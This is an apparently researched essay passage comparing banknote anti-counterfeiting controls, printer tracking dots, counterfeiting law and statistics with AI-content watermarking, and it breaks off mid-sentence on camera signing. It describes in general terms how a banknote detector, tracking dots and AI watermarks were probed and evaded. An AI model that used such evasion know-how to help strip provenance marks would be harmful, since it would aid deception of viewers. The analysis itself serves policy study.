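Murdoch also inferred from response times that the detector runs a series of tests, from fast to slow, and keeps a running score. The programs blocked unaltered banknotes after a short time and opened unrelated pictures quickly, but they took a few extra seconds over borderline images. The detector might, for example, block any image that scores above 10, open any that scores below 0, and run the next test on everything in between, so that most images would need only the quick tests.

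Murdoch also measured how much of a note is enough to trigger detection. The program cut squares at regular starting points from a scan of a £20 note (3,524 by 1,906 pixels) and looked for the smallest that the detector still recognised. The smallest was 319 pixels wide, about 1.5% of the scan, and squares of 320 and 362 pixels from other parts of the note also worked. A signal Digimarc had repeated across the design would produce this result, but the experiment doesn't prove the system works this way.

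Murdoch next tested removal by applying thirteen kinds of alteration to a section of the note, including compression, rotation, resizing and blurring, and adjusting each one to find the mildest version that prevented detection. Every kind worked at some strength, and the 2006 poster describes some of the successful changes as minor. This is a serious weakness in a detector meant to stop people who are trying to evade it.

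By querying the detector repeatedly, Murdoch, an outsider, learned how to hide a banknote from it, but he never managed to make it flag an ordinary picture as a banknote. Few results have been published, so someone with more time might have succeeded. Still, the results are consistent with a detector that its makers had adjusted to miss some banknotes rather than block ordinary pictures.

Because the detector ran on the user's own computer, Murdoch could do more than submit images and see the results. The 2006 poster mentions using debugging tools to observe intermediate results while the program ran. Murdoch also expected that a skilled user would find it easier to bypass the module than to work out its algorithm. An AI company that keeps its detector on its own servers prevents users from observing its intermediate results or bypassing it this way, but they can still query it repeatedly.

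### Dots on every page

Copiers and the CDS check for a mark that the central bank put on the original banknote. Printers that add tracking dots mark their own output, much as an AI image generator watermarks each picture it makes.

TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018) explains that almost all colour prints carry a pattern of tiny yellow dots, practically invisible to the naked eye, that encodes the manufacturer, the printer's serial number, and the date and time of printing. Investigators who read the dots on a forged note learn which machine to look for. The serial number doesn't identify a person, but sales or service records may lead to one.

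Outsiders can decode such patterns by comparing pages from printers they already know. If two pages from the same printer, made a few minutes apart, differ in only a few dots, they probably encode the time. Dots that stay the same on every page from one printer but differ on pages from another printer of the same model probably encode the serial number. This takes many samples and a lot of patience but doesn't require opening a printer.

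Richter, Escher and colleagues at the Technical University of Dresden studied the dots in 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers (*Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents*, 2018). Some of the prints came from the German research centre DFKI, which had studied the dots in 2005. The researchers found types of pattern that nobody had described before and built an app that decodes the dots automatically.

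Knowing the code also helped the researchers defeat it. The Register's *German researchers defeat printers' doc-tracking dots* (2018) explains that their method adds dots in the right places to make the original pattern unreadable. In principle, someone who knows the code could also print a pattern that points to another person's printer. Both attacks are unsurprising, because the mark's protection depends mainly on people not noticing or understanding it.

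The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained US government documents through freedom-of-information requests. Sophos, a computer-security company, reports that the EFF thought the documents suggested that all major printer manufacturers may have agreed to build in some kind of tracking. The EFF also warned that probably all recent commercial laser printers add a tracking code, and that the code need not consist of yellow dots. A page on which nobody can find dots may therefore still carry another kind of mark.

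The privacy objection is that printers mark everything, because they cannot distinguish a counterfeit note from a leaflet, a medical letter or a leaked memo. The Register says the dots helped to identify Reality Winner, who leaked a document from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Investigators used an anti-counterfeiting measure to find a journalist's source, though people who support prosecuting leakers may welcome that.

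The central banks' CDS avoids this problem because it stores no record of who tried to copy a note. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* cites independent testing that found no effect on individual privacy. An AI watermark that only marks a file as AI-made also reveals far less than a serial number and a time. But if a company put an account number in the watermark, the objection to tracking dots would fully apply.

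A page can still be traced after its tracking dots are covered up. Sophos describes other methods that don't need a deliberate mark, such as analysing the fine patterns of ink dots in a printed picture or looking for slight distortions in the shapes of printed characters. These methods are the paper equivalent of forensic detection, and investigators once used similar ones to trace typewritten letters.

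### Products outside the schemes

None of these controls covered every device. Banknote News' *Recommended reading* says that older scanners and image editors don't interfere with pictures of banknotes. When Adobe added the module to a new version of Photoshop, the copies people already owned kept working as before. This gap shrinks as old equipment breaks down, although people can keep using old software for a very long time.

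Open-source software left a more lasting gap. Anyone can read and change the code of GIMP, a free image editor, so if its developers added a banknote check, any user with some programming skill could remove it. In a June 2004 mailing-list post, *Security clampdown on the home PC banknote forgers*, Horns asked whether a law would mean banning GIMP, and whether its developers would get the detection software at all. Central banks had kept the algorithm secret even from Adobe, so they could hardly publish its source code.

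A GIMP user still needed a picture of the note and a printer, however, and some scanner software and printer drivers also contained the CDS. The Observer reports that some printers stopped after an inch or so of a banknote and printed the address of a website about the rules for reproducing money. A counterfeiter who wanted to avoid the system needed unprotected products at every step, which was probably not difficult in 2004 because so much older equipment was still in use.

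### The law that Europe considered

Some European officials wanted to make the controls compulsory. In the written question *Veiligheidsnormen voor beeldbewerking bij scans van bankbiljetten* (2004), the MEP Schmid asked the European Commission whether it planned to make the central banks' mechanism a mandatory security standard. In June 2004, The Observer expected a legal draft by the end of the year.

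The European Central Bank's *Euro banknotes* (August 2004) confirms that the bank wanted an EU-wide law requiring manufacturers and importers of computer hardware and software to build the CBCDG's modules into their products. The ECB had announced a public consultation. According to European Sources Online, the law would have targeted products that can capture images, move them into or out of a computer, or edit or produce them for counterfeiting. Depending on how courts interpreted the reference to counterfeiting, the law could have covered almost every camera, scanner, printer and drawing program on the market.

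McCullagh objected that the plan assumed that users cannot modify their software and that its suppliers are subject to European law. Neither is generally true of open-source programs. GIMP's developers could have made the check an optional part that users can leave out when they build the program, and McCullagh thought that some of the main developers were in California and might not care what a European government demanded. Lawmakers who want open-weight AI models to mark their output face the same difficulties.

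The law seems never to have been passed. European Sources Online reports that OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, stalled on it while the CBCDG negotiated with the industry, and that the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Commission reserved the right to propose legislation if those talks failed. The ECB's annual reports for 2004 and 2005 don't mention a mandate where they describe its work on counterfeit deterrence. The 2005 report does say that use of counterfeit deterrence systems grew enough to create a lot more work for the centre that evaluates them.

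Other countries may have gone further. The CBCDG's FAQ, written when the group had 32 members, says a number of countries were considering legislation, import restrictions or a preference for protected products in government purchasing. It doesn't name the countries, and it describes adoption by manufacturers as voluntary.

Because the big manufacturers were already cooperating, a mandate would have added less than it seems. It would mainly have affected companies and volunteers who had not joined, and open-source developers outside Europe were the hardest of these to reach. It would also have legally required every maker of a small drawing program to include a module it could not inspect. The voluntary scheme covered the products that most people used, with much less political difficulty.

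### Why the gaps did limited damage

Even if a counterfeiter gets a perfect scan past every control, a home printer can't add the raised print, paper watermark or hologram. The Observer notes that counterfeiters usually couldn't get the special paper either.

People who used copied notes looked for places where nobody would examine them. Some mixed their copies into large batches of real money. Others used vending machines that accepted poor copies. A person who bought a £2 train ticket with a fake £20 note received £18 in genuine change. Copying only the printed image could be enough for these uses, so the gaps in the scheme did cause losses.

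The damage was nevertheless modest. In 2004, when the CDS was new and many older products lacked it, the authorities received 594,000 counterfeit euro notes. That was about 67 for every million genuine notes in circulation, nearly five times the rate in 2025. Even then, the ECB judged that people could detect almost all counterfeits by feeling, looking and tilting. The total was similar in 2005, at 582,000. These figures don't measure how many counterfeits the CDS prevented, but they show that money remained usable while the software controls had many gaps.

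The CBCDG calls the CDS one of several layers of protection, alongside the features that the public can check. The comparison with AI images becomes difficult here because a picture from an unmarked generator is already finished, and its maker doesn't need to find special paper or imitate a hologram before posting it.

Physical features have also become somewhat less of an obstacle for counterfeiters. In an opinion on EU funding for the fight against counterfeiting, the European Central Bank (2025) still counts deterrence systems among its responses to digital copying. But it also cites the growing supply of high-quality counterfeits and imitation security features on the internet, which spares forgers much of the difficult work. The opinion also mentions notes with altered designs. A copier or program that looks for a signal from the genuine design may not block a redrawn note.

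## Criminal penalties and the record of counterfeiting

A counterfeiter who got around the controls on copying still risked prison, and in the United States could be imprisoned just for possessing the right paper for making banknotes.

### What the law forbids

The basic list of offences dates from the League of Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of Counterfeiting Currency* (1929), which has been in force since February 1931. In the text that the U.S. State Department publishes, the member countries agree to punish people who fraudulently make or alter money, pass counterfeits, or import or obtain them in order to pass them. They also agree to punish anyone who fraudulently makes or obtains tools "peculiarly adapted" for counterfeiting.

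The convention lets each country set its own sentences for counterfeiting. It deals mainly with forgers who print one country's money in another, where the police may have little reason to care. Members must punish the forgery of foreign money as severely as the forgery of their own, and treat counterfeiting as grounds for extradition. Each must also have a central office that exchanges sample notes, descriptions of forgeries and counterfeiters' fingerprints with its counterparts abroad.

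The European Union's *Directive 2014/62/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) goes further and requires, for example, that a country's maximum sentence for making counterfeits be at least eight years in prison, though judges can give less. The American figures below come from sections 471 to 474A of the U.S. Code's *Title 18*, which contains most federal criminal law.

| Act | EU: the maximum sentence must be at least | US: maximum sentence |
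|---|---|---|
| Making counterfeits | 8 years | 20 years |
| Passing them | 5 years, with lighter penalties allowed for people who received the note in good faith | 20 years |
| Obtaining them in order to pass them | 5 years | 20 years |
| Making or possessing the means of counterfeiting | A prison term of any length | 25 years |

Congress made offenses involving plates, digital images and special paper class B felonies, which have a general maximum sentence of 25 years. Someone who has the paper but hasn't printed anything can therefore face a longer sentence than someone who has printed a stack of notes. This makes some sense because good paper is much harder to get than a scan.

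Section 474A of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to possess paper that is similar to that of dollar notes and suitable for making them, unless the Treasury has authorised it. Prosecutors don't have to prove an intent to defraud. They do have to prove it for the offence covering digital images, since anyone with a phone can photograph a banknote. Congress also told the Treasury to make sure that businesses, hobbyists and the press can still use such images legitimately.

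EU and US law both protect individual security features. The EU directive covers the fraudulent making or possession of holograms, watermarks and other protective components. US law makes it a crime to possess an essentially identical copy of an ink, thread or other feature that the Treasury has adopted as a "distinctive counterfeit deterrent". But the Treasury adopts a deterrent by publishing it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so this offence does little to protect a feature whose existence officials want to keep secret.

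The EU directive also lists computer programs and data among the forbidden tools, but only if they are peculiarly adapted for counterfeiting. A program written to produce printable euro notes would probably qualify, but the image editor GIMP would not, even when a counterfeiter uses it, because almost everyone else uses it legally. Lawmakers who want to punish the makers of tools for removing AI marks have to make a similar distinction between tools built for that purpose and general-purpose software.

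One offence in the directive involves notes that no detector could identify. An employee of an authorised printing works might print extra notes with the real plates, paper and inks, and these would have every genuine feature, including the secret ones. Preventing this depends on guarding and counting the materials, and on the threat of prison.

### Why nobody gets their money back

The Bank of Canada's *Regarding the prevalence and impact of counterfeiting in Canada* (2025) states that no central bank reimburses people who accept a counterfeit, because all have concluded that reimbursement would encourage counterfeiting. For example, a counterfeiter could take home-made notes to the central bank and pose as a victim.

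Reimbursement would also weaken the incentive to check. If one in 10,000 of a shop's $100 notes is fake, a cashier who catches every fake saves the shop an average of one cent per note checked, which is already little reason to hold up a queue. Full reimbursement would reduce that saving to zero. Cashiers would stop checking, and counterfeiters would soon find out.

The policy is hard on people who unknowingly accept a fake note. The Bank of Canada calculates that a food shop with a 5% profit margin has to sell about $2,000 worth of goods to recover the loss from one fake $100 note. This calculation comes from a sworn statement the Bank wrote for prosecutors to use in court, so the Bank had a reason to emphasise the harm, but the arithmetic is right. The EU directive, adopted in 2014, puts the financial damage from euro counterfeiting since 2002 at €500 million or more.

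People who hand in a counterfeit note are not reimbursed, which gives otherwise honest people who find one in their wallet a motive to commit a crime by spending it. Lawmakers have long been uneasy about punishing such people like professional forgers. When Norway signed the 1929 convention, it reserved the right not to extradite people who had accepted a counterfeit in good faith and then passed it on. The EU directive lets countries punish them with a fine, although the maximum penalty in law must still include prison. The US section on passing counterfeits does not treat them separately.

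### A counterfeiter's expected gain

A simple formula shows how checking and punishment affect a counterfeiter's profit:

Expected gain per note = pV − c − qF

Here p is the chance of passing the note, V its face value, c the cost of making and distributing it, q the chance that it leads to punishment, and F the punishment's cost to the counterfeiter in money. Suppose, for illustration, that a fake €20 note costs €3 to make and distribute and has a 90% chance of passing, and that one note in 1,000 leads to a punishment equivalent to losing €50,000. The expected gain is 0.9 × €20 − €3 − 0.001 × €50,000, or −€35, compared with +€15 without the threat of punishment.

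This counterfeiter would pass or try to pass about 1,000 notes before getting caught. The notes would bring in €15,000 in profit, and the punishment would then cost the counterfeiter €50,000.

The threat of punishment works in this example even though only one note in 1,000 leads to it. The gain reaches zero when q is 0.0003, or about one note in 3,300, so the police could do much worse and still deter a counterfeiter who knew the odds. Checking alone could not do this, because without punishment cashiers would have to refuse more than 85% of fakes to make counterfeiting unprofitable. People in the Dutch experiments who could both see and feel a note came close to that rate, but only by rejecting too many genuine notes.

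In reality, the two kinds of protection depend on each other. A cashier who refuses a note lowers p, and may also raise q by giving the police a description or a number plate. A careful counterfeiter tries to avoid this by selling notes in bulk to people who take the risk of spending them.

Nobody seems to know q, which is the weak point of the formula. *The Economics of Counterfeiting* (Quercioli and Smith, 2015) cites a US Secret Service estimate that close to 99% of counterfeiting arrests end in conviction. But that is the chance of punishment after an arrest, and most counterfeit notes never lead to one. The EU directive required member states to collect figures on offences, prosecutions and sentences, which would help. However, the European Commission found in its review of the directive that almost none had put this requirement into national law, according to a summary on Parltrack,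 a site that tracks EU legislation.

### When people adjust how closely they check

The formula treats p as fixed, but cashiers check notes more carefully when they have heard about fakes. Quercioli and Smith built a model in which both sides adapt. Counterfeiters choose whether to enter the business and how good to make their notes, and everyone else chooses how much effort to put into checking.

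Quercioli and Smith model the passing of fake notes as a "hot potato" game. Someone who accepts notes loses money only if another person hands them a fake, they miss it, and the next person catches it. Checking is therefore more worthwhile when fakes are common. It is also more worthwhile when other people check carefully, because a missed fake is then harder to pass on.

New counterfeiters keep entering until there is no profit left. In the simple formula, that happens when

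p = (c + qF) / V

In the €20 note example, qF would be €5 rather than €50 if only one fake in 10,000 led to punishment. If 90% of fakes passed, each would earn €10 on average, and counterfeiting would spread. People would then check more carefully, and counterfeiting would stop growing when only 40% of fakes passed, since (3 + 5)/20 = 0.4.

If the government doubles the punishment, qF rises to €10, and counterfeiters break even when 65% of their fakes pass. Cashiers then catch only 35% of fakes, down from 60%, because fakes have become rarer and they check less carefully as a result. Quercioli and Smith prove a more general version of this result, in which counterfeiters can also change the quality of their notes. Heavier penalties reduce counterfeiting, but they also reduce checking, so the public relies more on the police.

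The model also predicts that higher-value notes attract better fakes and closer checks. Some evidence for this comes from the Federal Reserve Banks, which receive worn and surplus notes from commercial banks and find counterfeits that everyone else has missed. Fake $1 and $5 notes tend to be the worst imitations, yet an unusually large share of them reach the Federal Reserve. That share falls as the denomination rises, up to $50, which suggests that people hardly look at low-value notes.

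Quercioli and Smith designed the model to explain patterns they had already seen in the data, so its good fit is not an independent test. They also assume that people never mistake a real note for a fake, but van der Horst and colleagues found that people sometimes do. Neither problem affects the main point, which is that a low counterfeiting rate can coexist with very casual checking as long as people would start checking carefully if fakes became common.

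### The record in euros and dollars

The count of counterfeit euro notes fell to 444,000 in 2025, or 14 per million, after several years of increases. Eunews (2025) reported 554,000 for 2024, or 18 per million. The ECB attributed much of that rise to a comparison with unusually low numbers after the COVID-19 pandemic. Mitchell's *Euro Counterfeits Go into Reverse* dates the upward trend to 2021. More than half of the 2025 counterfeits were €50 notes, and the ECB says that almost 97% were found in the euro area.

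The Bundesbank's *Fewer counterfeits in circulation* (2026) reports about 30,000 counterfeit notes in Germany in the first half of 2026, 4.3% fewer than in the previous six months. The number of fake €100 notes rose, while all other denominations saw a fall.

Between 2004 and 2025, the number of counterfeit euro notes fell by a quarter, from 594,000, while the rate fell by almost four-fifths, from 67 per million genuine notes. The rate fell more because there are now about three and a half times as many genuine notes in circulation, judging from the same figures. If circulation had stayed at its 2004 level, the 2025 count would have given a rate of about 50 per million.

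Many of the extra notes may be sitting in drawers and safes. Currency News' *PPM Gives False Sense of Security About Counterfeiting* argues that the rate should be based on notes people use for payments. In the United Kingdom, only 2.6% of adults mainly used cash for everyday shopping in 2023, and they bear most of the risk of receiving a fake. The article also points out that a good counterfeit may change hands several times before anyone notices it, but is counted only once.

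Quercioli and Smith estimate that about one US dollar note in 10,000 is counterfeit. This is the share of notes in circulation that are fake at a given moment, while the ECB's rate counts the fakes found during a year, so the sevenfold gap between the two figures doesn't mean that counterfeiting is seven times as common for dollars as for euros. Quercioli and Smith put the American public's losses at $80 million in 2011, more than twice the figure for 2003.

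Secret Service data also show that police seized about 90% of counterfeit money before it entered circulation from 1970 to 1985, but only about 20% from 2000 to 2007. The rest reached the public. Digital printing is the likely reason. It accounted for 14% of the fake $20 notes passed in 1995 and more than 98% in 2004. Traditional counterfeiters needed a press, skilled workers and a large print run, so police had an operation they could raid. Someone with an ink-jet printer could make a few notes at home as needed.

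### Canada's surge and recovery

Canada had one of the worst outbreaks of counterfeiting in a rich country. A Bank of Canada summary gives 21,200 counterfeits for 1992, and by 2004 the number was 26 times as high. The Bank's article *The Canadian Journey* (2007) links the surge to rapid advances in computer technology, which came while the Bank was preparing a new series of notes.

One operation in Windsor, Ontario, put 70,000 fake $100 notes into circulation from 2001. At its height there were about four fakes for every 10,000 genuine $100 notes, so a cashier who took ten $100 notes a day would have received a fake about once every eight months. Yet a survey soon after the first news reports found that about 15% of retailers between Windsor and Montréal had put up signs refusing $50 or $100 notes, which meant turning away customers with genuine ones. The RCMP (2005), Canada's federal police,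 reported that some shops in the United States refused Canadian money altogether.

The table shows fakes found after someone had passed them. The early counts come from the Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2006* and the later ones from the RCMP's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency* (2026).

| Year | Counterfeits passed | Per million genuine notes |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 552,700 | 470 |
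| 2005 | 402,568 | 326 |
| 2006 | 287,088 | 221 |
| 2014 | 62,418 | 36 |
| 2024 | 22,478 | 9 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 42,175 | about 17 |

The rate of 470 for 2004 is from the RCMP, and the rate of 9 for 2024 is from the Bank of Canada. The rate for 2025 is an estimate that assumes the number of genuine notes hardly changed. The estimated rate is still below the Bank's target of 30, but the number of counterfeits passed almost doubled in a year.

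The long decline was also uneven. The count had already fallen to 53,536 in 2010, according to the Bank of Canada's *Information on the prevalence of counterfeiting in Canada* (2020). It was higher in 2014, dropped to 16,445 in 2015, doubled by 2019, and fell again when the pandemic began.

### Design, policing, detection and cash use

The Bank of Canada credits the fall in counterfeiting after 2004 mainly to better notes and successful police operations. In 2004 it began issuing notes with a holographic stripe, a watermark portrait, a colour-shifting thread and a see-through number, and it withdrew the old ones quickly. By the end of 2006, the new series made up 87% of the notes in active circulation, excluding the $5 note, which the Bank had only just upgraded. Over the same period, the police broke up several counterfeiting operations, courts became less lenient, and the Bank trained retailers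 to check notes. Because these changes coincided, the annual figures can't show how much each one contributed.

An earlier episode gives clearer evidence that note design reduces counterfeiting. *The Canadian Journey* recounts that in 1973 the authorities found more than 950 counterfeits for every million genuine $50 notes. The Bank was replacing its notes with a multicoloured series, whose subtle tints were hard to reproduce on the offset presses that counterfeiters used. Quercioli and Smith calculate that the rate of passed fakes fell 93% to 99% from its peak, depending on the denomination. The rate fell for one denomination after another as each new note came out, a pattern that a change in policing would be unlikely to produce. The effect lasted only until counterfeiters got better equipment.

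The polymer notes that Canada began introducing in 2011 had a similar initial success. Central Banking's *Counterfeiting rate ‘extremely low’ for Canadian polymer notes* reports a counterfeiting rate of 0.56 per million for these notes when they made up three-quarters of those in circulation. This rate somewhat overstates the benefit, because counterfeiters could still copy the older paper notes, and many did.

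Coin World's *Canada's use of polymer for notes thwarts forgers* (2016) repeats a claim that polymer caused the 74% fall in passed counterfeits in 2015. The RCMP's breakdown makes this doubtful. Fake $20 notes accounted for more than three-quarters of the drop, and their number had been unusually high the year before. Such a sudden change in one denomination looks more like the end of a few large counterfeiting operations than the effect of a material already in use for several years.

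The recent increase shows that polymer hasn't solved the problem. In 2015 the RCMP recorded 65 counterfeits made by offset printing, counting both passed and seized notes. In 2025 it recorded 111,077, or 60% of the total. Large presses are thus back in use in Canada, although the Bank of Canada's statement for the courts stresses that counterfeiting no longer requires them. Police seized 143,004 notes in 2025 before anyone could pass them, three times as many as in 2024. Counterfeiters were again printing in bulk, as they did before home printers, so there were large stocks for police to find. The Bank plans to respond with a more secure $20 note in early 2027, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

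Better detection is the hardest factor to measure, because it initially increases the number of counterfeits found. If every shop in Canada bought a good detector tomorrow, the figures would rise next month as shops found fakes already in circulation, then fall later if counterfeiters gave up. The Bank reported in 2006 that retailers were checking notes much more carefully, but it gave no number. In the euro area, tested machines remove fakes that people have missed, so they can't be passed again, but the ECB's totals don't show how many fakes this deters.

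Falling cash use probably explains some of the low figures during the pandemic, when people had fewer chances to pass a fake. It doesn't explain Canada's earlier recovery, because the number of counterfeits fell by 90% between 2004 and 2010, much faster than people could have given up cash. A return to cash didn't obviously cause the latest increase either, since Felt, Chernesky and Welte (2025) found in *2024 Methods-of-Payment survey report* that Canadians' use of cash had not changed since 2020.

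Design and policing are therefore the best explanations for Canada's recovery after 2004, though the evidence can't separate their effects. Euro counterfeiting has stayed low for two decades, but much of the apparent improvement comes from the growing number of genuine notes. The Brussels Times' *Over 250,000 counterfeit banknotes withdrawn from circulation* (2019) reports 251,000 counterfeits in the first half of 2019, which suggests that the total for that year was also about half a million.

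New designs are also expensive. Canada spent almost $20 million to develop its polymer series, and the notes cost 23 cents each to make instead of 10, although they last about four times as long. Banks, shops and operators of vending and gaming machines spent about another $100 million adapting their equipment.

### Forgeries beyond the reach of the police

Penalties do little when the counterfeiter is a government. The best-known case is the "Supernote", a fake $100 note that Quercioli and Smith call the best counterfeit ever made. They attribute it to North Korea, which has denied making counterfeit dollars. By their account, the forgers bleached $1 notes to get genuine paper and printed on it with intaglio, the process that gives real dollars their raised print. A cashier who relied on feel would therefore have accepted it.

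Quercioli and Smith also write that banks cannot detect the Supernote. At least one institution can, because the Secret Service has given it a catalogue number. But Quercioli and Smith's Federal Reserve data suggest that commercial banks struggle to detect good $100 counterfeits. The share of counterfeits that only the Federal Reserve catches falls as the denomination increases, then rises again at $100.

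A government that protects its own forgers reduces q in the expected-gain formula to almost zero. To use invented numbers again, a fake $100 note that costs $20 to make and has a 95% chance of passing then earns about $75 on average. Increasing F tenfold barely changes this, because F is multiplied by q. A hostile government might even accept a loss on each note if it wanted to damage confidence in the currency.

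US and EU law both claim authority over forgers abroad. Section 470 of the US Code covers people who make counterfeit dollars outside the United States. The EU directive requires euro countries to claim jurisdiction over foreign forgers of the euro when the counterfeits are found on their territory, partly because there are many illegal print shops outside the Union. But a court needs a defendant to try, and a government that prints counterfeits is unlikely to hand over the people who make them. Police can still arrest the couriers and dealers who bring the notes to market, which makes the counterfeits harder to sell but does not stop their production.

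## What a mark proves on money and on AI content

Daniel Dennett's 2023 essay "The Problem With Counterfeit People" proposed EURion as a model for AI watermarks. Dennett wrote that beating the protection on modern currencies isn't worth the effort for almost anyone, even governments. The Supernote may be an exception. The essay is still the fullest argument for protecting people from AI fakes the way central banks protect money, but there are objections to each of its premises.

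### Dennett's argument

Dennett begins by saying that societies have always treated counterfeiting as a serious crime because it undermines the trust on which everyone depends. An AI system that passes for a person does similar damage. In the passage Wadler quotes, Dennett argues that democracy needs the informed consent of the governed, and that whoever uses such systems to control people's attention will end up controlling the people. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, calls Dennett's essay alarmist and finds it notable that he is scathing about AI researchers, many of whom are his fans.

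The remedy, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* also discusses, starts with a mark that Dennett believed computer scientists could make almost indelible. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which attackers removed hidden watermarks almost perfectly while barely degrading the picture or sound. They expect the most capable attackers, such as governments, to defeat every marking method they examined. Dennett's premise holds up better against people who make no effort to remove the mark, since the watermark on the fake McConnell picture survived screenshots. But some generators don't apply a mark at all.

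Dennett's proposal also depends on phone, computer and television makers installing software that interrupts a fake with a warning. Scanner and software companies did something similar for central banks without a law, which makes this more plausible. Apple (2026) has announced that it will support SynthID to help iPhone users identify AI images. But a phone can only warn about marks it can read, and it can't distinguish a fraud from a retouched holiday photo. If it interrupted both, many users would probably start dismissing the warnings.

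Labeling a post as AI-generated may also be the wrong way to warn people about misinformation. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research by Wittenberg and colleagues in which labels about AI origin reduced belief in misleading posts but had little effect on whether people intended to engage with them. Labels that warned of possible deception were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation, but a watermark detector cannot determine whether a post is deceptive.

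Finally, Dennett wanted severe penalties for people who disable watermarks or pass on content that has lost them, and he wanted AI companies to be liable for misuse of their products. In the formula for a counterfeiter's expected gain, heavier penalties increase F, the loss from punishment, but with AI fakes the problem is that q, the chance of being punished, is low. A forged banknote is evidence of a crime because it imitates a genuine note, whereas a missing watermark isn't evidence of anything, since most pictures without one never had one. A prosecutor would have to show that the picture once had a watermark and that the person who shared it knew this. It would be easier to hold companies liable, but the easiest companies to sue include those that already mark their output.

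Deciding what to ban is also harder with AI content. Only the central bank may issue banknotes, so anyone who passes off an imitation is committing fraud. But people use AI pictures as illustrations, jokes and adverts, usually without wanting to deceive anyone. Dennett was mainly targeting something narrower, software that pretends to be a person. A law against that pretence would avoid part of the problem, but it wouldn't need a mark on every picture.

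EURion is an unusual model for AI watermarks because counterfeiters want to hide it, at least until they have copied the note. They want to reproduce the other features, such as the hologram and the raised print, because people and machines check for these on the finished note. A hoaxer wants to remove an AI watermark to avoid detection, just as a counterfeiter wants to hide EURion from the copier.

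### Marks on silver

DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) instead compares AI marking to hallmarks, the tiny stamps on the back of a silver spoon. England has used hallmarks for nearly seven centuries. An independent assay office tests the metal and stamps it with symbols that show its purity, where and when it was tested, and sometimes who made the piece. In this comparison, the provider of an AI system is the assay office, the deployer that publishes its output is the silversmith, and the viewer is the shopper who checks the stamps.

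A hallmark has to survive cleaning and mean the same thing to every dealer, whichever office struck it. The second requirement is easy to overlook with euro notes because one institution decides their features. AI companies use different watermarks, so even a mark that survives is useless to an editor whose detector can't read it.

The comparison fits badly in other ways. An assay office is independent of the silversmith and tests the metal before striking it, whereas an AI provider marks its own output. A silversmith also wants the hallmark because it helps sell the spoon. DLA Piper compares visible AI labels to a notice that the spoon is electroplated rather than sterling. A dishonest dealer would want to remove such a notice.

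### What a missing mark means

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) explains how this difference affects engineers. A traditional watermark should be hard to forge because it shows that something is authentic, while an AI watermark should be hard to remove because it shows that something is synthetic. Route Fifty's *AI and the new rules of digital trust* (2026) points out that the older marks helped only people who stopped to look. However, someone who checks a banknote and finds no mark has strong evidence that it is counterfeit.

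Suppose one note in 10,000 is fake, 90% of fakes have no hologram, and wear has destroyed the hologram on one genuine note in 100,000. Among ten million notes, 900 fakes and about 100 genuine notes would have no hologram. A missing hologram raises the chance that a note is fake from 0.01% to about 90%, so the cashier should refuse the note.

With an AI watermark, finding nothing makes it less likely that AI made the content, but how much less depends on how many AI items carry a mark. If false positives are so rare that they can be ignored, the chance is

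P(AI | no mark) = a(1 − c) / (a(1 − c) + 1 − a)

Here a is the share of all content that AI made, and c is the share of this AI content with a mark that the detector can read. If 300 of 1,000 pictures come from AI generators, a is 0.3. If c is 0.9, the detector misses 30 AI pictures and finds no mark on 730 pictures in total, so a picture with no detected mark has a 4% chance of being AI-made. If c is 0.5, the chance is 150 in 850, or 18%. If c is 0.1, it is 270 in 970, or 28%, so the editor knows hardly more than before the check, when the chance was 30%.

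Even the 4% may mislead an editor, who mostly wants to know whether a picture is deceptive, because c may be lowest for deceptive pictures. Someone planning a hoax can choose a generator that applies no watermark, or remove the mark and check with a public detector that it is gone, while a designer making an advert has little reason to do either. In the next example, 90% of harmless AI pictures carry a readable mark but only 20% of deceptive ones do.

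| | Total | Mark found | No mark found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures made without AI | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Harmless AI pictures | 250 | 225 | 25 |
| Deceptive AI pictures | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| All pictures | 1,000 | 235 | 765 |

Finding no mark lowers the chance that a picture came from AI from 30% to 8.5% (65 in 765). But it slightly raises the chance that the picture is a deceptive AI picture, from 5% to 5.2% (40 in 765). A negative result reduces the risk of deception only if deceptive AI pictures are more likely to carry a mark than pictures in general, and in this example they are less likely to, at 20% compared with 23.5% of all pictures. A positive result is also a weak warning, because only 10 of the 235 marked pictures are deceptive. The table leaves out real photographs with false captions, which no AI watermark can expose.

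These figures are invented, and many hoaxers are careless. The fake pictures of McConnell and Maduro, for example, both carried SynthID. But these cases don't show that c is high for hoaxes in general, because fact-checkers who use SynthID will naturally find the fakes that carry it.

People may also read more into a missing label than the numbers justify. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports an "implied truth effect" from earlier research on credibility warnings. When only some items carried a warning, people found the others more credible, even after the researchers explained the labelling policy. *Unspectacular Feed* cites a study of AI labels on images with a similar result. The labels made participants less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images, as intended, but more likely to believe false claims illustrated with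 human-made images. They also made participants more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. For text, *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes research in which labels reduced trust even in true headlines, because readers assumed AI had written the whole article.

Susser and colleagues would rather use watermarks to measure how much AI content there is in a medium, much as epidemiologists test wastewater instead of individual patients. If a music service finds a mark on 15% of new tracks and knows that half of all AI tracks carry one, it can estimate that AI made 30% of the new tracks without accusing any particular musician. If it doesn't know what share of AI tracks carry a mark, it can conclude only that AI made at least about 15%.

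### How a camera signs a picture

Central banks mark genuine banknotes, and the closest equivalent for pictures is a camera that digitally signs every photograph it takes. The C2PA standard for such signatures comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

A signing camera contains a private key, a secret number that should never leave the device. The matching public key can check signatures but can't create them, so it is safe to publish. A certificate, which is a small signed file, links the public key to a named signer such as the camera's manufacturer. C2PA (2025) explains that a hierarchy of authorities issues these certificates, as it does for websites and signed PDF files.

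When the photographer presses the button, the camera goes through these steps:

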